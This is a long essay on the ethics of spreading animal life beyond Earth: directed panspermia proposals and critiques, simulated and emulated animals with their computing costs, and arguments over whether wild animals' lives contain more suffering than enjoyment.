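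A reader of Šimčikas's article asked how wild animals in space settlements would differ from farmed ones if people had created, fed and monitored them. Šimčikas suggested calling them "managed animals" and kept the distinction because their purposes differ. Farmers keep animals for products, so crowding them saves money. In a park, people want the animals to look natural, which could mean deliberately leaving in hunger and predation.

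Someone would have to keep the factories running on a terraformed planet, because without fresh particles the planet would cool and most of its animals would die. But probably nobody would look after individual animals across 144 million square kilometres, so they would still be wild.

People might feel more responsible for animals they had put on another world than for those already living in Earth's forests. Šimčikas proposes testing this with surveys. If people do feel this way, the "managed" argument would have some support even for planets, since every animal would be there because of a human decision.

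## Seeding life on other worlds, by design or by accident

Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of other worlds with microbes. Unlike a terraformed Mars, which would need people or machines to keep it warm, it would need no upkeep after launch. The organisms would travel for thousands or millions of years, and the senders would almost certainly never learn what happened to them. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that an alien civilisation might have started life on Earth this way. Since then, several scientists have proposed that humanity do the same for other planets.

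### What the advocates would send

The chemist Michael Mautner has argued for seeding other worlds since the 1970s. *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivations for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds* (Mautner 1997) describes capsules about as wide as a human hair, each holding up to a million freeze-dried microbes. Solar sails, thin sheets pushed by sunlight, would carry them at 0.05% of light speed, taking about 45,000 years to reach Fomalhaut, a young star 23 light years away. Mautner estimates from the amount of comet dust Earth sweeps up that a habitable planet would eventually collect one in 100,000 of the capsules orbiting near it. A gram of payload contains about ten million capsules, so around a hundred per gram would land.

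Few suitable stars are close enough to aim at individually, so Mautner prefers clouds of gas where many stars are forming at once. His example is the Rho Ophiuchi cloud, 520 light years away, whose dense part holds 78 young stars. He would send packets a millimetre in radius, each on a sail 35 centimetres in radius. Gas stops small packets sooner than large ones, and packets of this size would pass through the thin outer cloud and stop in the dense clumps that are collapsing into new planetary systems. There they would break up into capsules, some of which would fall onto young planets, while others would end up inside comets and asteroids that might hit a planet later. Only about one capsule in ten trillion would reach a planet, so landing a hundred of them would mean sending about 110 tonnes.

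Radiation is a serious problem for this plan. Mautner calculates that a 200,000-year trip would expose the microbes to 20 kilograys, enough to kill or badly damage most kinds. At the same rate, the million-year trip to Rho Ophiuchi would expose them to about 100. In a passage of *To seed or not to seed* quoted by Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) point to a bacterium that survives 140 kilograys when dried and frozen, which would be just enough for the longer trip.

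*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) proposes the Genesis project, in which a robotic craft would carry a small gene laboratory and build microbes on arrival instead of transporting live ones. Gros, a physicist in Frankfurt, would choose planets that stay habitable for between a few hundred million and two billion years, which may be too short for complex life to develop unaided.

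*Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros, 2019) describes the craft as weighing several tonnes and travelling at 1,000 kilometres a second, so it would take more than a thousand years to reach even the nearest stars. To stop, it would switch on a superconducting loop 50 kilometres in radius, whose magnetic field would push against the thin gas between the stars. It would then drop tiny capsules from orbit.

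Gros also suggests a new kind of target, planets around small, dim stars called M dwarfs. Most rocky planets at the right temperature probably orbit these stars. M dwarfs are much brighter when young, enough to turn a planet's oceans to vapour and split the water. The hydrogen escapes and much of the oxygen stays behind. Gros thinks this oxygen might stop life from starting, partly because a cell needs about 13 times more energy to make its basic ingredients when oxygen is present. If he is right, the galaxy could contain a great many planets that can support life but where it never began. He says this still needs a lot of research.

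Both plans include eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up all animals and plants. Mautner would add simple multicellular organisms to speed up "higher evolution". Gros hopes for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced most of the main animal groups about 540 million years ago. Animals would therefore be an intended result of these projects.

### From a launch to an animal

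Natural panspermia, in which rocks carry life between worlds, faces many of the same obstacles. In *Natural Panspermia to Earth*, Turyshev (2026) treats moving organisms as a separate problem from keeping them alive and establishing them on the new planet. Seeding can produce sentient animals only if the planet also starts out lifeless, the microbes evolve a very long way, and nobody uses or destroys the planet in the meantime.

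The probabilities below are invented to show how the steps combine. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The payload reaches the planet | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The planet has no life and would not have gained any | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| The microbes survive and spread | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |
| They evolve into sentient animals | 1 in 20 | 1 in 8,000 |
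| Nobody uses or destroys the planet first | 1 in 5 | 1 in 40,000 |

The second step matters because seeding might add no animals to a planet that already had them or would have gained them anyway. This step is also hard to check. Gros would abandon a mission if the craft detected life from orbit, but he admits that, as Mars shows, very sparse life is hard to rule out. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* raises the same difficulty when discussing a proposal to spread life on interstellar comets.

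Life existed on Earth by about 3.5 billion years ago and eukaryotes by about 1.8 billion, but most animal groups appeared only about 540 million years ago. Seeding a planet with eukaryotes could save over a billion years, but animals might still take another billion or more to evolve. Soryl and Sandberg think genetic engineering could make evolution on the new planet about 1,000 times faster. Even if it did, animals would also need oxygen, which builds up only as dead organisms are buried. Gros's figures imply that Earth would need about 110 million years to bury its present store of organic carbon at today's rate, and faster mutation alone wouldn't shorten that. An M-dwarf planet already rich in oxygen could avoid this delay, but oxygen at several times Earth's total air pressure would poison most animals now alive.

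The last step may be the least likely. Packets launched to Rho Ophiuchi today would take about a million years to arrive. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's self-replicating probes, launched in the meantime at half the speed of light, could get there first, and its owners could catch the packets, mine the planets or settle them. Slow seeding would therefore matter most if humanity dies out or never expands, and in those futures nobody from Earth could help the animals.

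As with terraforming, even a low probability per planet can produce a large expected total if enough planets are seeded. With these probabilities, the expected number of planets with sentient animals is 0.00025 if ten are seeded, one if 40,000 are seeded, and 7,500 if all of the galaxy's estimated 300 million habitable planets are seeded. If each of those 7,500 had as many animals as Earth for as long, the total suffering would be thousands of times what has occurred here. Mautner thinks the carbon in one solar system could supply enough microbes to seed every new planetary system in the galaxy over five billion years.

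The outcomes could be very uneven even if the expected number stays the same. If the last two steps depend on facts common to every planet, such as how easily animals evolve and whether humanity expands, there would be a 1% chance that both steps succeed everywhere and a 99% chance that at least one fails everywhere. Seeding 40,000 planets would still produce an average of one living world, but with a 1% chance of 100 and a 99% chance of none. Seeding more planets would increase the number of living worlds in the bad outcome but not its probability.

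### Is more life better?

Since no human would benefit from the seeded planets, advocates need another reason to send life. Mautner argues that complex life is unique in nature and that all life on Earth is one family. He concludes that humanity's main purpose is to protect and spread life, and he calls seeding the ultimate altruism. This is a form of biocentrism, the view that living things have value in themselves, whether or not they feel anything.

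*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) makes a more careful argument that we have a duty to spread life unless stronger reasons count against it. Sivula reasons that it is better for life to exist than not, and that life could last far longer elsewhere than on Earth, which will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years. Sivula adds that life may be rare in our galaxy and that a catastrophe could destroy humanity before it sends life elsewhere.

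Sivula adapts a thought experiment about the last person alive to support the claim that life is valuable in itself. This person knows that all other life will die painlessly after her, and that she could save some of it with a fair amount of effort. Most people think she would be wrong not to try, even though no human would be left to care. The example is persuasive, but people probably imagine a forest, rather than the millions of young animals that would starve in it.

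According to Sivula, how good seeding would be depends on what has value and how common life already is. "Weak" biocentrism here means the view that only some life, such as complex or sentient life, has value.

| What has value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed |
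| Complex or sentient life | Strong reason | Strong reason | Little reason, unless life from Earth is special |
| All life | Very strong reason | Depends on whether diversity matters | Unclear |

Sivula points out that people disagree about whether extra life adds value, adds less and less value, or makes no difference, but none of these views treats it as bad. If these were the only considerations, someone unsure which view to believe should favour seeding, because the worst result would be a waste of money.

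That reasoning fails once sentient animals are involved, because the outcome can then be much worse than wasted money. Sivula accepts this, and discusses the objections that seeding could destroy native life and that it could multiply suffering. He thinks careful choice of targets could largely deal with the danger to native life, but he finds suffering harder to answer. We don't know whether suffering predominates in nature on Earth, whether it would elsewhere, or whether anyone could seed a planet in a way that prevented it. He recommends waiting until research settles some of these questions. In *Essays in space ethics* (2025), Sivula still finds compelling reasons to preserve life by seeding, but he argues for caution because the results could be extremely good or extremely bad.

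### Creating animals that nobody can look after

The philosopher Gary O'Brien had already reached a firmer conclusion. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), he examines the values that seeding might serve and focuses on the case where sentient animals evolve. O'Brien argues that wild animals on Earth suffer because of how natural selection works. It leads to scarcity, because populations grow until something limits them, and to antagonism, because many animals live by eating or outcompeting others. Since seeded life would also evolve by natural selection, he predicts that suffering would prevail there too and that the mission's value would be negative.

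The prediction about scarcity is fairly secure. Whether scarcity would lead to more suffering than happiness is less certain, because that depends on how intense the good and bad experiences are. Someone could accept O'Brien's account of evolution and still think the animals would have good lives on balance.

O'Brien's other argument doesn't depend on that step. It draws on procreative ethics, which concerns when it is acceptable to bring someone into existence. It isn't enough for parents to expect that a child will have slightly more pleasure than pain, since they also have to look after the child. O'Brien argues that creators have such duties to any sentient beings they create. People who seed a planet can't fulfill these duties, because they will die perhaps a billion years before the first animal feels anything.

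Some readers of Centauri Dreams objected that this would also count against having children, but parents can give care that people launching microbes can't. A better objection is that every animal on the seeded planet would have parents of its own, and whoever sent a microbe may not owe anything to its descendants a billion years later. O'Brien can answer that these descendants are the whole point of the mission. That answer works well against Gros and Mautner, who want complex life to evolve, but less well against someone who only wants microbes.

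### What it costs to wait

Soryl and Sandberg compare biocentrism with welfarism, the view that only the welfare of sentient beings matters. They treat these as two extremes, with most other moral views in between. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg says that he leans towards one and Soryl towards the other. Seeding is close to an obligation under biocentrism, whereas under welfarism it could turn a dead but peaceful planet into what Sandberg calls a "suffering machine".

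Their main result is a call for a temporary moratorium, not a single estimate of the value of seeding. The moratorium would last at least until people can predict the long-term outcome well enough to make a decision that holds up under different moral views. Their reasons include uncertainty about both facts and values, the difficulty of reversing a launch, and the lack of any global coordination.

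They also estimate what a biocentrist would lose by waiting. As the universe expands, about three galaxies a year, containing roughly a billion potentially habitable planets, move permanently beyond the reach of anything launched from here. Sandberg warns of "cosmic time pressure", but the yearly loss is a tiny share of what remains. Armstrong and Sandberg counted 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of their fastest probes, so a delay of a thousand years would lose fewer than one in a million. Craft as slow as those of Gros and Mautner could never reach such distant galaxies anyway.

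Extinction is a much better reason to hurry. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of not surviving the next century. If that is right, waiting a century means a 1 in 6 chance of permanently losing the opportunity to seed life. A biocentrist could reasonably think more research isn't worth that risk. Welfarists would mind losing the opportunity only if they expected the seeded animals to have good lives. They can add that humanity could seed planets later but could hardly undo the seeding, an asymmetry that *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* also stresses.

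### The most optimistic group decides

The moratorium would have to bind everyone who could launch. When many groups can each take an action alone, it will happen if even one of them judges it to be good. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can lead to a bad result even if everyone means well and most groups judge correctly.

Suppose seeding is a mistake, and each group able to do it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. With five such groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. With 50 groups it is 92%. These figures assume the groups err independently. Groups that read the same papers and argue with each other would tend to be right or wrong together, which would lower the 92% figure.

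The curse applies more to directed panspermia than to the other ways of spreading animals. Farms in space would need settlers who kept wanting meat, and a terraformed Mars would need constant warming, so later generations could stop either one. A single seeding launch can be enough, and it may be impossible to recall. The payload is small (Soryl and Sandberg think one kilogram would be enough), and the senders don't need anyone's cooperation after it leaves. Sandberg expects small nations and wealthy individuals to be able to afford seeding very soon.

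He may be right about a launch, but the cheapest missions are also the least likely to work. A kilogram of spores on a simple sail could not check for native life or choose a landing site, and it would be exposed to radiation for a very long time. Gros's craft would have better odds, but it would need a large laser array, a working gene laboratory and electronics that last for millennia. Few groups could build one today. Advanced AI could make the engineering much cheaper, and the curse would then apply to missions that might succeed.

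Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group could block seeding forever. That would be a serious loss if seeded life turned out to be good. But while most groups remain unsure, a mistaken pause is easier to correct than a mistaken launch.

### Microbes that travel by accident

Spacecraft can carry microbes accidentally, so space agencies clean spacecraft bound for places that might support life. Microbes carried this way would face nearly all the steps in the table above, with worse odds at most of them.

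Within the solar system, reaching another world is easier than establishing animal life there. The organisms carried there would mostly be bacteria, and on Earth eukaryotes evolved about a billion years after modern bacteria appeared. The available habitats are also poor. Mars is harsh even for microbes, and although moons such as Europa may have oceans, thick ice would block sunlight. By Gros's figures, chemical energy from volcanic activity could support only a 400th to a 4,000th of the growth that sunlight supports on Earth. Bacteria might live in these oceans, but animals would have little to eat and perhaps no oxygen.

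There are also only a few such places, so their number can't make up for the low odds at each one, as it might across a galaxy. People or machines would probably reach any microbial colony on Mars within a few centuries, long before it produced anything sentient.

Targets outside the solar system are hard to hit. Five spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving the solar system, but none was aimed at a planet beyond it. Mautner calculates that even a capsule aimed at one star in Rho Ophiuchi, travelling at the sail's speed, would have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of reaching that star's habitable zone.

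Settlers could spread animals by accident much more easily if they brought soil. Greenhouse soil might contain mites, worms and springtails, and some could escape if a wall failed. On Mars today they would die within minutes or go dormant. On a warmed Mars with some oxygen in the air, they might survive and breed, without a billion years of evolution having to happen there first.

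## Simulated animals and ecosystems

A simulated animal would need only a computer and power, not soil, air or a planet. Tomasik, who expects machines to dominate the long-term future, included such animals in his essay on spreading wildlife. In a later guest post for an animal charity evaluator, he argued that an advanced civilisation would have a lot of computing power left after running its industry, much as people in rich countries have money left for hobbies. It might use some of that computing power to run virtual worlds with animals in them.

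### Why anyone would simulate animals

Tomasik's simplest examples are recreational. Descendants of people who love nature might want to see a simulation of Earth's past, with animals that behave convincingly. Players might hunt monsters, and animals might appear in the background of worlds made for other purposes, as when an insect is caught in a web in a virtual living room. University of Essex's *We might one day create virtual worlds* (2022) describes a future in which game characters are as clever as we are and run on computers as big as planets, and raises the question of what their creators would owe them.

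Biologists might evolve artificial creatures to study evolution. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik adds that a superintelligence curious about aliens might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. Since most wild animals die young, an accurate simulation would include many early deaths. Some environmentalists might simulate forests that nobody visits, because they value nature for its own sake.

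Simulated animals also have nearer-term uses. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a simulated fly could help companies screen pesticides and neurological drugs by showing how a compound affects particular neural circuits. AI developers already train agents in simulated physical worlds, and they might add predators and food shortages if these taught the agents useful skills.

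These uses need very different amounts of detail. A game needs a deer that looks frightened, while a drug company needs a simulated brain that responds as a real one would. A simulation accurate enough to replace mice in pain research might itself feel pain. Many tests need much less detail. When a school student suggested using virtual animals in place of laboratory ones, Tomasik agreed that simple digital models should replace live animals where possible.

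### What would make a simulated animal matter

There are at least three ways to put a mouse in a virtual field, and all three could look the same on screen. An animation moves a picture of a mouse along a path. A behavioural model keeps track of hunger and danger and chooses actions, perhaps after learning from rewards. A nervous-system simulation calculates the activity of a mouse's neurons and uses that activity to move its body.

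An animation of a mouse almost certainly feels nothing, because nothing in the computer represents how things are going for the mouse. Some other simulations are harder to judge. People disagree about whether simulating a feeling produces a real one, as simulating a calculator produces real addition, or only represents it, as a simulated storm represents rain without making anyone wet.

Theories of consciousness give different answers:

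| Theory | What consciousness requires | Behavioural model | Nervous-system simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Broadcasting information to many parts of the mind | Conscious if its program does this in a similar way | Conscious if the real animal is and the copy keeps the broadcast |
| Higher-order | Representing one's own mental states | Conscious only if it monitors itself in the right way | Depends on the species, and doubtful for insects |
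| Integrated information | Physical parts that strongly affect one another as a whole | Almost none on ordinary chips | Almost none on ordinary chips, however exact the copy |
| Biological views | A living body | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A being can suffer only if it is conscious and some of its experiences feel bad. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik gives most weight to programs that learn by reinforcement, represent experiences as good or bad, and broadcast this information widely. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, and writes that if human sentience is a boulder, that of today's game characters might be a grain of sand. Many characters already have hit points, a crude measure of their own condition, and some act to protect them.

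Tomasik doubts that self-monitoring is essential. When people examine their own feelings, they use the part of the mind that monitors the rest, so they naturally think that part matters most. He gives the example of a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. She says she can't see an object shown only to her right hemisphere, but the hand that hemisphere controls can reach for it. He finds it implausible that only the half that talks is conscious. The example is good evidence that a mind can have experiences it doesn't report, but it doesn't show that a few lines of game code have experiences. Tomasik is also more inclined than most people to find traces of mind in simple systems. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him describe his view as a kind of panpsychism, which holds that mind is present to some degree throughout nature.

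### Worms, flies, fish and mice on computers

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches an animal's outputs, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the processes inside its brain. Someone who thinks feelings depend on those processes should care mainly about emulations. Nobody has a complete emulation of any animal. The counts below come from the report's online edition, except the mouse's synapse count, which is calculated from the report's figures for synapse density and brain volume.

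| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | No reliable count | Holding the gaze steady, and swimming along with moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | Responses to taste, and circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 220 billion | Parts of the cortex, with largely inferred wiring |

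A wiring diagram of an animal's neurons reveals little by itself. In 1986, biologists published the connectome of the worm C. elegans, which maps the connections between its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models of the worm would still need almost ten times as many recordings of its neurons as exist.

Fruit-fly models have attracted the most attention. A model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons are needed for feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives the model's accuracy as 95%, and Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* gives 91%. Both describe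 this as accuracy in predicting behaviour, which is a much bigger claim than accuracy in predicting which neurons respond.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, connected this model to a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events such as touching food into currents in sensory neurons, and activity then spreads through the network. A few output neurons control the body, with two for turning, one for forward speed and one for extending the mouthparts. The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon couldn't trace the nerves that run to the muscles and used ready-made movement patterns instead. The fly can't form long-term memories because its connections never change. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its link to the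 body. The company hoped to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

A newer connectome includes the fly's nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Soon after its release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, and one commenter worried that the fly was being tortured. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned only one track and barely used its vision, and several other projects relied mainly on extra software. A connectome also leaves out the exact strength and timing of each synapse. These gaps make Mineault's conclusion plausible, but nobody knows which missing details matter for consciousness, if any do.

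Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a simulation works like a real animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, but they called it "biologically meaningless" because no animal has that brain in that body.

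Mouse simulations are far less complete. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in dense detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have to infer most of the wiring in larger models. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that supercomputers can now run simplified simulations of mammal-sized brains. Zanichelli and colleagues treat human-scale simulations, one of which used 14,000 graphics chips, as tests of feasibility. These simulations show that computers can handle the size of the network, but this is far from producing something that acts like a mouse or a person.

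### How many insects fit in a data centre

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a simulated mouse takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower speed treats a neuron as a single point, and the higher one divides it into five compartments. A mouse has about 3,100 synapses per neuron, so if nearly all the memory holds synapses, each one takes 5 to 10 bytes. A fly would then need

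50 million synapses × 5–10 bytes ≈ 0.25–0.5 gigabytes

The fish in this estimate is a larval zebrafish, which suits the argument about wild animals because most fish die young. Without a synapse count for the larva, the memory needed to simulate it has to be estimated from the mouse's memory per neuron, which may be too high for a fish.

For comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical peak at over 100 billion billion (10<sup>20</sup>) operations a second. Each chip had 80 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of about 8 million gigabytes. xAI was planning to double the cluster, and the largest clusters have kept growing.

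| | Fish larva | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 30–400 billion | 40–560 billion |
| Memory | 1.5–3 GB | 0.25–0.5 GB |
| Animals the processors could run | 250 million–3.3 billion | 180 million–2.4 billion |
| Animals the memory could hold | 2.7–5.3 million | 16–32 million |

Memory therefore limits how many animals the cluster could simulate. The whole cluster could hold a few million fish larvae, or as many flies as there are arthropods in 230 to 460 square metres of average soil, about one or two tennis courts. Mites have smaller brains than flies, so the true area would be larger. The cluster might use some of its idle processing power to run the animals faster than real time, though moving data between chips would limit the speedup. The estimate leaves out bodies, plants, weather and brain chemistry.

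Someone must also map a brain before copying it. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result by hand another $7–21 billion. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 a neuron, or $10 million for a whole larva, and automated checking is lowering this cost. Once a brain is mapped, each extra copy costs only the computing.

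### Would anyone pay for the detail?

The computing power required is a strong objection today. Simulating the insects under two tennis courts would take one of the world's largest computers, which nobody would use for that, and no simulation now running is anywhere near the scale of an s-risk.

This objection is much weaker for a civilisation that can use the power of a star. Suppose a cluster like Colossus needs 150 megawatts. The swarm of solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would capture about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, enough for almost 10<sup>18</sup> such clusters. Without any improvement in chips, these could simulate more than 10<sup>25</sup> flies, over a million times the number of arthropods in Earth's soils. Building that many chips would take a huge amount of material, but Tomasik notes that a civilisation could turn almost any planet into computers, whereas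 few planets could support wildlife.

A better reason to expect few sentient simulations is that most users wouldn't need them. *The digital sphinx* shows that a convincing fly doesn't require a fly's brain, so a games company has no reason to pay to simulate one. A virtual forest also needs detail only where a visitor is looking. Most of its insects could be animations, or not exist until someone turned over a log.

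Shortcuts don't always remove whatever might suffer, though. A simple behavioural model that learns to avoid injury might have something like pain even without simulated neurons. On global workspace theory, consciousness depends on how a program uses information, which a designer could preserve while leaving out every biological detail. Shortcuts also defeat the purpose of some projects. A drug test needs accurate responses, and an environmentalist who values an unvisited forest for its own sake wouldn't want it to disappear when nobody was looking. Sentient simulations would probably use a small share of all computing, mostly in research and in projects where authenticity matters.

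Simulated animals could be most of a civilisation's minds even if they used only a small share of its memory. By the estimates above, one mouse takes as much memory as about 4,000 flies. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so with the same memory per neuron, a simulated person would take as much memory as about 5 million flies. If a civilisation spent 99% of the memory it used for minds on simulated people and 1% on simulated insects, there would be roughly 50,000 insects for every person. The insects would make up nearly all of the total if every mind counted equally, but only 1% if minds were weighted by memory. How much the insects mattered would depend on the weighting, on whether such simple minds feel anything, and on how bad their lives were.

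### Leaving out the pain

The designers of a virtual ecosystem would have far more control than the managers of a terraformed planet. They could leave out parasites, feed animals that were about to starve, limit the strength of pain signals, or switch off an animal's nervous system before a predator bit it. Tomasik suggests borrowing the "three Rs" of laboratory animal welfare: replace computations that resemble suffering, reduce their number, and refine the remaining ones to be more humane, even if this lowers performance.

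The cap would be hard to apply to a copied brain, because someone would first have to find which activity corresponds to pain. It would be easier to apply to a behavioural model, where programmers choose the penalties, though they might not know whether a penalty felt like anything.

If simulated animals evolve and those that react strongly to injury leave more offspring, selection will tend to restore something like pain unless the designers keep that part of the program from changing. They could do this in a game or a nature park, where the animals don't need to evolve, but not in a study of how pain evolved.

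## Whether animals in new ecosystems would have lives worth living

The harm done by filling a planet with wild animals depends on what their lives would be like. If most of them enjoyed being alive, a terraformed Mars could be one of the best things people ever make. Many writers on wild-animal suffering expect most of them to have bad lives, mainly because so many animals die young.

### What early death does and doesn't show

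In a stable population, a pair of fish that lays 2,000 eggs over a lifetime leaves about two surviving young, and the other 1,998 or so die early.

A fish population on a new planet would grow at first, but even if it doubled every generation, each pair would still lose 1,996 of its 2,000 young. The growth also could not last long, because thirty doublings turn a thousand fish into a trillion. Horta and Rozas add that animals with many offspring colonise empty territory faster than those with few. They were writing about cold parts of Earth that climate change is warming, but the point applies even more strongly to a warmed Mars.

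Horta and Rozas are pessimistic about many wild lives because animals that die so young have barely any chance to enjoy themselves. But the death rate alone doesn't determine whether suffering predominates in a species. Suppose the two surviving fish live for three years and enjoy twelve waking hours a day, or about 26,000 hours between them. If each of the 1,998 others takes an hour to die, suffering outweighs pleasure only if an hour of dying feels more than about 13 times as bad as an ordinary hour feels good. If predators swallow them within a minute, dying must feel about 800 times as bad. If they starve for a whole day, it need only feel about half as bad. If only one in ten of them has developed enough to feel anything, these thresholds rise tenfold.

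These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any wild species. Adding up hours is also a moral choice, because it lets the pleasures of two adults make up for the deaths of 1,998 young. Someone who looks at each life separately may not accept that.

### Ng's proof and its correction

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to prove that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, a claim he called the "Buddhist premise". He assumed that enjoyment evolved to reward behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering to punish behaviour that doesn't. He reasoned that both must use some of the animal's resources, since otherwise nothing would limit their strength. He also assumed that producing enjoyment takes about as many resources as producing suffering, and that each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before.

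Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found a mistake in the proof. In the model, natural selection makes the difference between how success and failure feel as large as a fixed budget allows:

maximise f(C<sub>E</sub>) + f(C<sub>S</sub>), subject to C<sub>E</sub> + n C<sub>S</sub> = M

Here f(C) is the strength of a feeling that uses C units of resources, and M is the total available. A successful animal's enjoyment uses C<sub>E</sub>, a failing animal's suffering uses C<sub>S</sub>, and n is the number of failures for each success. At the maximum, f′(C<sub>S</sub>) = n f′(C<sub>E</sub>), where f′ is the slope of f. Since f flattens out as C rises, C<sub>S</sub> must be smaller than C<sub>E</sub>. Each failing animal's suffering is therefore weaker than a successful animal's enjoyment, and the gap grows as failure becomes more common.

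Total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if n f(C<sub>S</sub>) > f(C<sub>E</sub>). Replacing n with the ratio of the two slopes gives

f(C<sub>S</sub>) f′(C<sub>S</sub>) > f(C<sub>E</sub>) f′(C<sub>E</sub>)

Each side is half the slope of f<sup>2</sup>, so suffering is certain to outweigh enjoyment if f<sup>2</sup> flattens out as well as f. Ng required only that f flatten out. The table shows how much the added condition matters for the fish, which have 999 failures for each success.

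| How feeling grows with cost | One failing fish's suffering, compared with a successful fish's enjoyment | Total suffering, compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root of cost | 1/32 | 32 times as much |
| Square root of cost | 1/999 | equal |
| Cost to the power 2/3 | about one millionth | 1/999 as much |

All three curves flatten out, as Ng required, yet they give opposite answers. Groff and Ng then tried a logarithmic curve, which could also give either answer. With a budget of 1.2 units per animal, a species that loses ten young per survivor has net enjoyment, while one that loses 999 has net suffering. With a budget of 1 unit, losing ten young per survivor instead of two makes the average life slightly better. In a talk with the same title, Groff warned against reading much into what the budget represents.

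The correction matters because many people relied on the proof. Groff (2019) reports in *How much do wild animals suffer* that writers often cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates, all of which cite Ng. But the new result doesn't show that enjoyment outweighs suffering, and it doesn't affect the argument from early death. Michelle Graham, a wild-animal welfare researcher who responded to the talk, said there was almost no data for testing such models and suggested using them to generate hypotheses. She also doubted that failing to reproduce always means a bad life, since most ants never reproduce.

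### Whether pain fades when death is likely

One hopeful idea in the corrected model is that natural selection might have weakened pain in animals that are almost certain to die young, because strong pain would burden them heavily and teach them little. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little reason to protect an injured leg, but rejects it for sea turtles. A turtle that survives may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years, so it benefits from pain that teaches it to protect them. All breeding turtles descend from survivors, and hatchlings that will soon die inherit the same nervous system as those that will live.

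That is a good objection for turtles, which hatch as small versions of the adults. It is weaker for many fish and insects, whose newly hatched young have much simpler nervous systems and might become able to feel strong pain only later.

The same essay argues that the hopeful idea doesn't apply to hunger, fear or discomfort. An animal can learn from the pain of an injury, but hunger has to keep it looking for food, however common hunger is. Prey animals also stay anxious when no predator is near. Some suffering has no function, such as arthritis in old animals or illness from internal parasites that the host can't remove. The essay points out that an animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

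This is a plausible reason to expect more chronic misery than chronic bliss. The essay also argues that bad background states should be more common than good ones, because there are many more ways for a body to be out of balance than in balance. That doesn't follow so easily, because animals could still spend most of their time in balance, just as people spend most of their time at home even though there are many ways to be lost.

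It also argues that animals have adapted to particular temperatures, diseases and competitors, so random changes to these conditions will more often hurt than help. On Mars, animals would have weaker gravity and only some of the species they live among on Earth. But their descendants would gradually adapt, and settlers wouldn't choose the changes at random; they could leave parasites behind, for example.

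### The case for good wild lives

A few works support a more hopeful view of wild animals' lives, including Browning and Veit's *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023). In another, Gregory Mikkelson suggests that a fish's or turtle's pleasure in eating could make up for the early deaths of most of its siblings.

People who hold this view can accept that most young animals die and still argue that predators kill most of them quickly, that many die before they can feel anything, and that the adults' ordinary days are pleasant. In the fish example, a minute of dying would then have to be thousands of times as intense as an hour of normal life for the suffering to outweigh the pleasure.

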